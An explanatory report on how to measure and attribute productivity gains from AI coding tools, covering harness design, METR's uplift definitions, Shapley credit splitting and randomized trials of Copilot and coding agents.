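# How much of the productivity gain from AI coding tools comes from the tool alone, and what further gains require

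## What AI coding tools do, and the question about their benefit

AI coding tools use language models to write or change computer code. Some finish the line a developer is typing. Others take a task in plain English, edit the relevant files, run the program to see whether it works, and fix what fails. Running the models can cost a large company millions of dollars a year, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. The benefit to the buyer is harder to measure than the speed at which the tools produce code, because code must go through many more steps before anyone can use it.

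### From a request to a release

Customers of an online shop might want a small new feature that lets them download their past orders as a spreadsheet. Someone on the team writes this up as an issue, an entry in a shared task list where developers describe what they want and debate the details. Once they agree, one developer takes it on. The shop's codebase, meaning all of its system's source code, is stored in a repository that keeps every earlier version. The developer opens a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the main version, and writes a button for the account page, a routine that collects the orders, and another that turns them into a file.

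Along the way, the developer saves the work in commits. A commit is a set of related changes with a short description, and a colleague can undo it later without affecting the rest of the work. For that reason GitHub, where many teams keep their code, advises developers to put one isolated, complete change in each commit.

When the button works, the developer opens a pull request, which asks the team to look at the change before it joins the main codebase. Automatic checks start at once. Most are automated tests, short programs that run a piece of the code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. One test might create a customer with three orders and confirm that the file has three rows. Then a colleague reads the code and asks what happens to cancelled orders, and the developer adds another commit. Some repositories block the merge into the main codebase until a reviewer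 approves. Customers don't see the button until the team later packages the main codebase as a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, treat this sequence as a production line with six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with further design, coordination or checking. The production line does not include deciding that the spreadsheet deserves an issue, or customers finding the button and wanting it.

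### Which steps the tools take over

AI coding tools began with autocomplete. GitHub launched Copilot, the first such tool to be widely used, in June 2022. It reads the code around the cursor and proposes what comes next. A developer who types the name of a routine gets a draft of its body, and can accept or reject each suggestion. Chatbots followed within months, and by September 2023 two of the main code editors had a built-in chat window, though developers mostly used it to ask questions and copy the answers into their code.

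Coding agents that a developer supervises live, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the agent inside the editor Cursor, became available in early 2025. The developer describes the spreadsheet feature, and the agent searches the codebase for the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and tries again when one fails. The developer watches and approves changes as the agent works.

On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that works alone. A developer assigns it an issue as they would to a colleague. The agent runs in the cloud, where it writes and tests the code and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer hears nothing until the draft is ready for review. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code can work this way too. The table shows the role Demirer and colleagues assign to the tools at each layer.

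| Layer | Autocomplete | Agent supervised live | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Speeds up the developer | Writes; developer checks | Writes, with few or no checks on the way |
| Files | No role | Writes; developer checks | Writes, with few or no checks on the way |
| Commits | No role | Helps the developer | Makes them |
| Pull requests | No role | Helps the developer | Opens them; people review |
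| Projects | No role | No role | No role |
| Releases | No role | No role | No role |

In practice, the columns overlap. The same product can work under supervision on one task and alone on another, depending on the size of the task. Some teams now also run agents that review code, and some have stopped assigning tasks one at a time. *The Coming Loop*, an essay by a programmer who has watched this practice spread, describes queues of work in which a machine attempts a task and stops, and the surrounding software then checks whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the software restarts the attempt or passes the task to another machine.

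Developers also tend to add each new generation of AI coding tools to the ones they already have, so any reported gain has to be read against those existing tools. Microsoft's engineers had used autocomplete, chat and an agent in the editor before the company offered them command-line agents in early 2026. The roughly 24% rise in merged pull requests that Murphy-Hill and colleagues report is therefore a gain on top of older AI tools, and it provides little evidence of how using AI compares with using none.

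### The model and the harness

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file by itself. The harness is everything around the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) write that it includes the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way a tool's output gets back to the model, and the trimming of the conversation when it grows too long.

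The model and the harness work in a loop. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this loop from scratch in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* so that they could change one component at a time. In each turn, the model reasons about the task and names an action, such as searching for every file that mentions orders. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the history, which the model reads before naming its next action. A harness may also keep showing the model a written plan. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long job the harness has to shorten old results or replace them with a summary. Otherwise, a run that outgrows the window ends in an error.

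Harnesses differ a lot. mini-SWE-agent, which Liu and Han tested, gives the model a single command line and never trims anything. Claude Code adds special tools for reading, searching and editing, long instructions, and automatic trimming. Yet no harness was consistently best across seven models, and a component's value seems to depend on the model. Fan and colleagues found that the written plan helped weaker models succeed but mainly saved money with stronger ones.

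*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on the software designer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes the harness built into a product from the outer harness that its users build. The outer harness contains guides, such as a file of the team's coding conventions, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, such as tests, which show the agent afterwards what went wrong. A subscription buys the model and the built-in harness, so only the gains from those two can fairly be credited to "the tool alone".

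### Old code and technical debt

Legacy code is old code still in use. It often has few tests and little documentation, and the developers who wrote it may have left. Changing it is risky because nothing warns the developer or the agent when a change breaks behaviour that people rely on. Such systems need an outer harness more than most, but *Harness engineering for coding agent users* points out that building one is hardest there.

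Technical debt is the extra work that poorly built code adds to every later change. The metaphor goes back to *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on building financial software. If the spreadsheet button would take two days in a tidy codebase and takes three in this one, the third day is interest. The comparison with a loan can mislead, because a team that cuts corners to go faster starts to lose time within weeks rather than months, according to *Technical Debt*, another article on Fowler's site. Debt also doesn't depend on age, so a month-old prototype can have more of it than a twenty-year-old system.

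### How researchers measure a gain

In a randomized trial, developers are assigned the tool by chance. The groups then differ on average only in whether they have the tool, so a difference in results points to it. Researchers can also randomize things other than access to the tool. In an experiment with 151 participants, Borg (2025) first had developers add a feature to a web application, with or without AI. New developers then built on the results without AI, in a randomized trial that tested whether AI-assisted code was harder to take over. Trials are usually limited by their size or realism. Murphy-Hill and colleagues observe that studies which let developers bring their own work are more realistic but smaller, and they cite two with 19 and 16 participants.

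Most companies roll out a tool without randomizing who gets it, then compare productivity metrics before and after. A busy season or a new product can also change those metrics. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group. If adopters go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 14, while similar developers without the tool go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 4 minus 2, or 2 pull requests a month.

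The subtraction is only right if both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. That assumption may well fail, because people often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy stretch of work. Demirer and colleagues therefore compare each adopter with a developer who was equally active over the preceding 12 weeks. They take that developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who look like non-adopters today use AI privately. As a result, other changes between the two years can bias the estimate. To detect such bias, they check that the two groups followed the same trend before adoption, and they run the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI.

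### Two meanings of "most of the benefit"

The claim that most of the benefit comes from the tool can mean that the tool, added without changing anything else, accounts for most of the increase in a team's output so far. It can also mean that buying the tool has already secured most of what AI could ever bring the team. People easily confuse the two, but the tool's share of the gain so far can be very different from its share of the total possible gain.

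Two hypothetical teams each shipped 10 features a quarter before AI and now ship 15. In team A, the tool alone raised output to 14, and better tests added one more. The tool therefore accounts for 4 of the 5 extra features, or 80% of the current gain. But team A could ship 30 features if it fixed everything that holds it back, so it has achieved only 5 of a possible 20 extra features, or 25% of the attainable gain. In team B, the tool alone raised output to 11, and a long effort on tests and review added the other 4, so the tool accounts for 20% of the current gain. Team B could ship at most 16 features, so it has already achieved 83% of its attainable gain.

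If a manager in team A hears that 80% of the gain came from the tool and decides the job is done, the team misses out on 15 features a quarter. In team B, a manager who hears that the figure is 20% and looks for large further improvements will mostly be disappointed.

The two shares also need different evidence. A good experiment can estimate the tool's share of today's gain, although the credit is hard to divide when the tests would have helped a little without any AI. Nobody can observe the ceiling, so any figure for it is a forecast that depends on which future models and organisational fixes the forecaster allows for.

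### Where further gains might come from

Forecasters disagree most about what limits the gain. Some expect better models to bring most of what remains. They point to the releases of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that December. *November Inflection* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought a modest improvement had taken models past a threshold, allowing them to solve much harder coding problems. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, goes further. In *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, notes on an interview with him, he describes a choice between engineering work that extends a model's capability by perhaps 10–20% and waiting for the next model. Benchmark results support this view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that one harness solved 49.0% of its test tasks with an older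 Claude model and 73.2% with a newer one. But benchmark tasks come with a description and tests that determine whether the answer is right, and a company's own issues often lack both. If this camp is right, gains should rise with each new model even in teams that change nothing else.

Others think further gains depend on the code, people's skills and how they organise their work. The best-known case comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Drawing on a survey of nearly 5,000 professionals, its *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and dysfunctions. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives the example of a developer who writes code much faster, but whose code then piles up waiting for a manual security review.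 *Agent Harness Engineering* argues more narrowly that the harness accounts for most of the gap between what models can do and what users see.

On this view, the same model should yield very different gains in different settings. The consultancy INNOQ (2026) relays results consistent with this from a Stanford talk about 136 teams, with gains of 35–40% on simple tasks in new projects and 0–10% on complex tasks in old ones. Neither these figures nor DORA's survey can show that cleaning up a codebase would raise the gain, because teams with tidy code and good organisation differ from other teams in many other ways.

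A more sceptical view is that work other than coding limits the gain. If writing code takes a third of the time between an issue and a release, then even instant code shortens that time by at most a third. Economists call inputs like these complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. A team with clean code and skilled people would face the same limit, and would produce much more code but few extra releases. Demirer and colleagues find roughly that pattern. They also find that new apps have multiplied in the large app stores while total use of new apps has not grown. Their data exclude software that companies build for internal use, which is a large omission for many buyers of these tools. They also accept that the limit could move, since a model whose code needed less review would reduce the load on the reviewers who now delay releases.

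## Choose a measure of benefit and divide the credit

Which of these views fits the evidence depends on what counts as a gain. Suppose an agent writes the shop's spreadsheet feature in one day, and a developer would have needed two. The team has saved a day. It has raised its output only if it uses that day to build something else, and it has gained value only if customers or the business want what it builds.

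Anthropic's figures vary widely depending on the measure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, compiled several of them. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The median employee surveyed in March estimated their output at 4 times what it would be without AI. Kwa's model of a researcher's whole job, in which coding takes about half the time, gives a gain of around 2.5 times. In April, Anthropic described the effect of AI on its overall pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling.

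The number shrinks like this for ordinary reasons. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa notes that in METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per issue. People also generate code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as code to diagram every dependency between the tasks in a project. Research also includes thinking and running experiments, and overall progress needs computing power, which a coding agent doesn't supply. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling, so the 2.5 is one researcher's estimate. Even without it, someone could honestly report an eightfold gain or a less than twofold gain for the same company in the same half-year.

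### Time, speed and percentages

Researchers tend to report changes in time, while vendors and managers prefer multiples of speed. The speed multiple is 1 divided by the fraction of the old time that a task now takes. METR (2026) reports that one group of developers took 18% less time with AI. They needed 0.82 of the old time, so they worked at 1/0.82, or 1.22 times, their former speed. An earlier METR estimate of 19% more time converts to 1/1.19, or 0.84 times, the former speed.

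The interval around the 18% saving converts to speed in the same way. It ran from 38% less time to 9% more, so the speed could have been anywhere from 1.61 to 0.92 times the old one.

The percentage of time saved and the percentage increase in speed are nearly equal for small changes, but the difference grows quickly. Working 50% faster saves only a third of the time, while taking 50% less time doubles the speed. Taking 80% less time means working five times as fast, so a manager who reads "80% less time" as "80% more productive" understates a 400% gain on that work. The effect on total output also depends on how much of the working day the saving applies to.

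Some developers in METR's study said they chose different tasks once they had agents, favoring ones that suited AI. METR warns that a difference in time may then be a poor measure of the difference in value, a problem no conversion can fix.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In a note of May 2026, METR deals with this by defining uplift, the change in productivity that AI causes, in three ways.

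- Uplift on old tasks starts from the work people did before they had AI. It is the time that work takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose now that they have AI, including any work they do by hand.
- Uplift in value is the value of what people produce with AI divided by the value of what they produced without it, with people free to change their mix of tasks.

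In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The old tasks took 8 hours and would take 6 with AI, so the uplift is 8/6, or 1.33 times. The new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the uplift is 12/8, or 1.5 times. If the value of a day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 1.41 times.

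In general, let t⁰ and t¹ be the hours that each task takes without and with AI, and let x⁰ and x¹ be the number of times people do it before and after they get AI. Summing over all tasks:

- uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰
- uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹
- uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the conditions for this ordering. (This is Tom Cunningham of METR, not the Cunningham of the debt metaphor.) With AI, the engineer could do the old mix of work 1.33 times over in a day. Choosing another mix makes sense only if it is worth at least as much, so the day's work must be worth at least 1.33 times what it was before AI. Before AI, the new mix would have taken a day and a half, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in a day. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so the old mix must have been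 worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one. The day's work can therefore be worth at most 1.5 times what it was before AI.

The argument holds only if people choose the most valuable tasks, know how much AI helps with each, and get twice the value from doing twice as much of everything. Developers may instead pick tasks because they enjoy using the tool or want to learn it, and in METR's 2025 trial they badly misjudged their own speed. METR accepts that such problems could reverse the order in practice.

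The uplift in value lies between the uplifts on old and new tasks, and that range is wider when AI changes the time a task takes by more. In a second METR example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. The uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. As agents get better at whole projects, the range widens, and it matters more which of the three someone has measured.

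### The dashboard nobody would have built

Suppose a developer at the online shop spends an hour using an agent to make a dashboard that shows orders by region. It would have taken 20 hours by hand, and nobody would have built it without the agent. The developer spends the other seven hours of the day on ordinary work, which the agent doesn't speed up.

The uplift on old tasks is exactly 1, because the dashboard was not one of them. The uplift on new tasks is (7 + 20)/8, or about 3.4 times. Calculating the uplift in value requires an estimate of what the dashboard is worth. If it is worth two hours of ordinary work, the day's output is worth nine hours instead of eight, a gain of 12.5%.

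Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building interactive data dashboards, would not have been done otherwise. They also reported spending only slightly less time on each category of task while producing considerably more. A manager who tracked their hours would have seen little change, while one who counted finished pieces of work would have given every dashboard full credit.

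METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", as if AI had cut the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota. The buyer gets a better car, but isn't richer by the full difference in the old prices. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt, cutting months of effort to minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill nevertheless consider the gain modest, since someone who built almost no apps before can't have thought them worth much relative to the effort they took. In such cases, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by any factor.

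That inference is a little hasty, because the developer's past choice shows only that the dashboard was worth less than 20 hours of ordinary work. It could have been worth 19 hours, in which case the day's value would have more than tripled. Some software that nobody used to build was a luxury, but some was badly needed and too expensive, so a company has to look at how people use the result to judge its value.

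The same problem arises when someone multiplies a speed-up by a share of working time, because the share can refer to the day before AI or the day with it. The tables in Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, include a fivefold speed-up on 10% of a person's time. If the 10% refers to the day before AI, that work shrinks to 2% of the old day, and the uplift on old tasks is 8.7% (1/0.92). If it refers to the day with AI, the same work would have taken half a day without AI, and the uplift on new tasks is 40%. Cunningham also describes a person who spends five minutes a day on AI literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. Measured by how long the work would have taken by hand, that person does about 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day.

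For a team with a fixed list of work, such as a migration with an agreed scope, uplift on old tasks is the right measure. A company deciding whether its tools are worth the money needs to know the uplift in value. If the work has a natural unit of value, such as revenue, the company can try to measure that directly. Most teams can't, and will have to use uplift on old tasks as a lower bound on the uplift in value and uplift on new tasks as an upper bound.

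### Where the largest multiples come from

Many of the most striking figures describe tasks that people had already chosen to do with AI, so they are probably near the upper limit of the gain. METR produced a set of such figures from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that 7 of its technical staff ran in January 2026. The researcher estimated each person's time by counting the ten-minute windows in which that person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several sessions were open. A language model then read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its instructions were to leave out failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agent.

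Dividing the model's estimate of the time needed without AI by the time spent with AI gave factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as a soft upper bound on the real gain, and two findings support this. When staff estimated the time without AI for 34 samples, the model's estimate was usually higher than theirs. Some of the work also would not have been done without AI. For one person, this was true of 3.5 of the 8 pull requests checked, which made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

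The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. The person with the lowest average factor, 2.11, used Claude Code for about 1.26 hours on each active day. If everything else in an eight-hour day went at the old pace, the factor for the whole day would be about 1.17. At the other end, a colleague with a factor of 11.62 ran more than two main agents at once, on average. Running agents in parallel may have made that person much more productive, or the extra sessions may have gone to less important work. The transcripts don't show which.

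Another approach is to ask people about value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Three questions asked about value. One asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed. People therefore seem to recognise the difference between finishing tasks faster and producing more value, at least when asked carefully.

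The levels are less convincing than the gap. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers can misjudge their speed, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about two more. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR still thinks the survey's averages could be right.

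Epoch AI, a research group, used finished code instead of transcripts. It took the pull requests that 41 core contributors had merged into the public repository of OpenAI's Codex, and had three language models estimate how long each pull request would take an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier.

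The 2% share in that first quarter is unreliable because it represents only 2 of 101 contributor-days. The share was 1% or lower for the rest of 2025 and reached 5% in early 2026, so the rise is recent and fairly steep. The rise also concerns exceptional days, since about three-quarters of the contributor-days in the latest quarter came to less than 12 hours. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI presents the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently.

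Published studies don't share a common measure of benefit. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity or of something close to it. A typical paper used about five. Even for the time to complete a task, some papers recorded minutes and others used ratings on an agreement scale, so the reviewers could usually compare only the direction of an effect, not its size.

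The choice of measure also affects how positive the results look. Wittig and colleagues found that 71% of results based on perceptions were positive, against 55% of those based on objective measures. They call this analysis exploratory, since some papers contributed several results. One likely cause is the wording of surveys. A developer who disagrees with the statement "AI improves my productivity" might mean that it makes no difference or that it does harm, and the answer doesn't show which.

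### Dividing a gain between the tool and the code

Even a perfect measure of value would not tell us how much of a gain to credit to the tool. Dividing credit is easy for some causes. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle that accelerates under gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate each force from its own law and compare the two, and the forces add up.

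A coding tool and a clean codebase probably don't add up in that way. They are complements if the tool helps more in clean code than in messy code. Here is the output of an imaginary team under each combination, with its starting level set at 100:

| | Messy code | Clean code |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100 | 115 |
| With the tool | 110 | 150 |

The tool alone adds 10 and clean code alone adds 15, but together they add 50. The remaining 25 appears only when the team has both. (Simple compounding wouldn't explain it either, since 1.10 times 1.15 would bring output to just 126.5.)

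If the team buys the tool first, output rises by 10, and the later clean-up adds 40. If it cleans up first, that adds 15, and the tool then adds 35. Output goes from 100 to 150 either way, but the tool's share of the gain is 20% in the first case and 70% in the second. Whether most of the benefit comes from the tool therefore depends on which change the team makes first, even when the code and the tool are the same.

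Game theory has a standard way to settle on a single figure. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines the contributors arriving in random order. Each contributor's share is what it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. Two contributors can arrive in two orders, so the tool gets the average of 10 and 35, which is 22.5, and clean code gets the average of 40 and 15, which is 27.5. Each gets what it adds alone plus half of the joint 25.

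The shares add up to the full 50, and two interchangeable contributors always get equal credit. Shapley proved that only this rule meets both of these requirements and two more: a contributor that never adds anything gets no credit, and credits from separate games can be added. The split is therefore a defensible convention, but it doesn't measure how much the tool actually produced.

One of Shapley's own examples shows how much a player's credit depends on who else is in the game. A pair of gloves sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. If one person owns a left glove and another owns a right glove, each gets 50 cents. If a second owner of a right glove joins, the left glove owner's share rises to about 67 cents and each right glove owner's share falls to about 17 cents, although there is still only one pair to sell. Similarly, if a software team held licences for two equally good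 coding tools instead of one, each tool would get less credit, even though the team would ship the same software.

A manager can use such a split to assign credit for past gains, for instance between the budget for tools and the engineers who cleaned up the codebase, but it is a poor guide to the next decision. A team that has the tool and messy code would gain 40 from cleaning up, although the split credits clean code with only 27.5. A team that has both would lose 35 by cancelling the tool or 40 by letting the code become messy again, and those losses add up to 75, which is more than the entire gain. The split also leaves out costs. Clean code gets the larger share here, but a clean-up might take months of engineering time, while a subscription can start the same day. The split also doesn't show whether a team at 150 could reach 160 or 300.

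The split also requires all four numbers, and a company rarely has them. One that bought the tool and then cleaned up its code has measured 100, 110 and 150, but not what clean code would have achieved without the tool. If the missing figure is 115, the tool's credit is 22.5. If it is 140, clean code alone would have brought most of the improvement, the two don't interact, and the tool's credit falls to 10. Finding out would take developers willing to work in clean code without AI, and METR has had growing trouble recruiting people to work without AI.

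## Read the trials of access to the tool

The most direct evidence on the effect of the tool alone comes from studies in which some developers get an AI coding tool and nobody deliberately changes anything else. These studies measure what the tool adds to the developers' existing code, skills and routines. For the imaginary team above, such a study would correctly find a gain of 10 if the team's code was messy and 35 if it was clean, so the setting matters as much as the headline figure.

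In studies, developers using an AI coding tool took anywhere from less than half as long on a task to about a fifth longer than without it. The tools changed a great deal over the years these studies cover, so the early trials are now mainly of historical interest.

### Autocomplete on one small task

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial run in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. The researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked each to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Forty-five, chosen at random, got Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches. Everyone could see the same twelve automated tests, and the clock stopped once the code passed all of them.

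Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 21% to 89%. The Copilot group was 2.26 times as fast; the "55.8% faster" in the paper's abstract is the reduction in time.

The task suited the tool unusually well. The server was a toy program that turned the text of a request into a text reply, and METR's researchers later pointed out that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Participants didn't have to understand a large codebase or convince a colleague. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, so they had little reason to do more than make the code pass. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which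 sells Copilot.

Google ran a similar trial with its own engineers on a more complex task and found a smaller gain. Engineers with AI were about 21% faster after adjustment for other factors, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024).

### Autocomplete in three companies

Peng's freelancers didn't have to deal with the meetings, reviews and old code that are part of ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three workplace trials of Copilot. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt the tool. At Microsoft and Accenture, a random group of developers got access months before the rest. The manufacturer gave everyone access over about six weeks, in random order.

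Among 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but all three are uncertain enough that they could reflect the same underlying effect. The manufacturer's estimate has a standard error of 43 points, so it is nearly worthless and gets only about 6% of the weight in the average, while Microsoft's gets about 64%. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. The data that remain from it suggest a 39% drop in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including them lowers the average to 21%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite another workplace trial that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

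There may still be real differences between the companies. Accenture's developers change their clients' live systems, where each pull request goes through several reviews. Before the trial, they completed about one pull request every eight weeks, compared with almost one a week at Microsoft. Accenture also trained people and had managers encourage them, whereas Microsoft just sent an email. Those who took up Copilot at Microsoft may therefore have been the people who expected to benefit most. With only three companies, Cui and colleagues don't try to choose between these explanations.

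The 26% is the effect on developers who used Copilot because they got access, and many who got access never used it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023, more than five months after the start, raised that to 42.5%. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of using the tool by dividing the effect of access by the difference in use between the two groups. Over the first 29 weeks, Microsoft developers with access made 3.9% more pull requests than those without. The published estimates imply that access raised use of Copilot by about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks, and 3.9 divided by 0.18 gives an effect of about 22% on users. (The headline estimate covers a longer period and puts more weight on the weeks when use differed most.) This method assumes that access has no effect on people who don't use the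 tool. Dividing also magnifies the noise in the data, which is why the interval is so wide despite a sample of nearly 5,000 developers.

The smaller estimate applies to a manager who just buys licences and sends an email. At Microsoft and Accenture together, access raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cui and colleagues warn against basing forecasts on the early take-up, because developers have since become much more willing to use these tools. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot.

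### Experienced developers who took longer

Pull requests are an awkward measure of productivity because a developer can split the same work into more of them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, avoided this by timing real tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI. The trial paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. For each of 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. Developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, lists this as the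 first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. Developers' own estimates are a poor substitute for measured times, and they can also understate the gain. In Peng's experiment, participants estimated a 35% gain in productivity, well below the measured one.

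Becker and colleagues also reviewed screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it, and doing nothing visible on screen. Waiting took 4% of the time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9%.

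The researchers then examined 20 possible explanations for the delay. They found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects extremely well, with an average of five years and 1,500 commits behind them, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.
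- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works.

For nine others, the evidence was mixed or missing. Some developers may have overused AI because they were in an experiment, or put up with slower work because it took less effort. AI may also have made the tasks bigger, since developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use it. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though those with experience of it slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. The researchers found evidence against the remaining six, including outdated models, cheating and the choice of statistical method.

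None of the five favoured explanations is well established. Random assignment shows that AI caused the delay for these 16 people on these tasks, but it doesn't show why, because nobody randomised task familiarity or project size, and comparisons within so small a group are weak. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and say their results are consistent with large savings in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

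### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers lost confidence in it. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

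The minus sign means that tasks took less time. *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, a summary published online, wrongly describes the −4% as a remaining slowdown. Some posts presented the −18% as an established productivity gain, and Bowley (2026) corrects them in *METR's developer productivity research*. The intervals for both estimates include zero, and METR itself calls the data an unreliable signal.

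METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more and more developers refused to take part. Those who refused were likely the ones who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

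Keeping a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two. AI would cut the total time by 23%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

The trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with and without AI, such as writing more tests or documentation in one condition, so the times were not for equivalent work.

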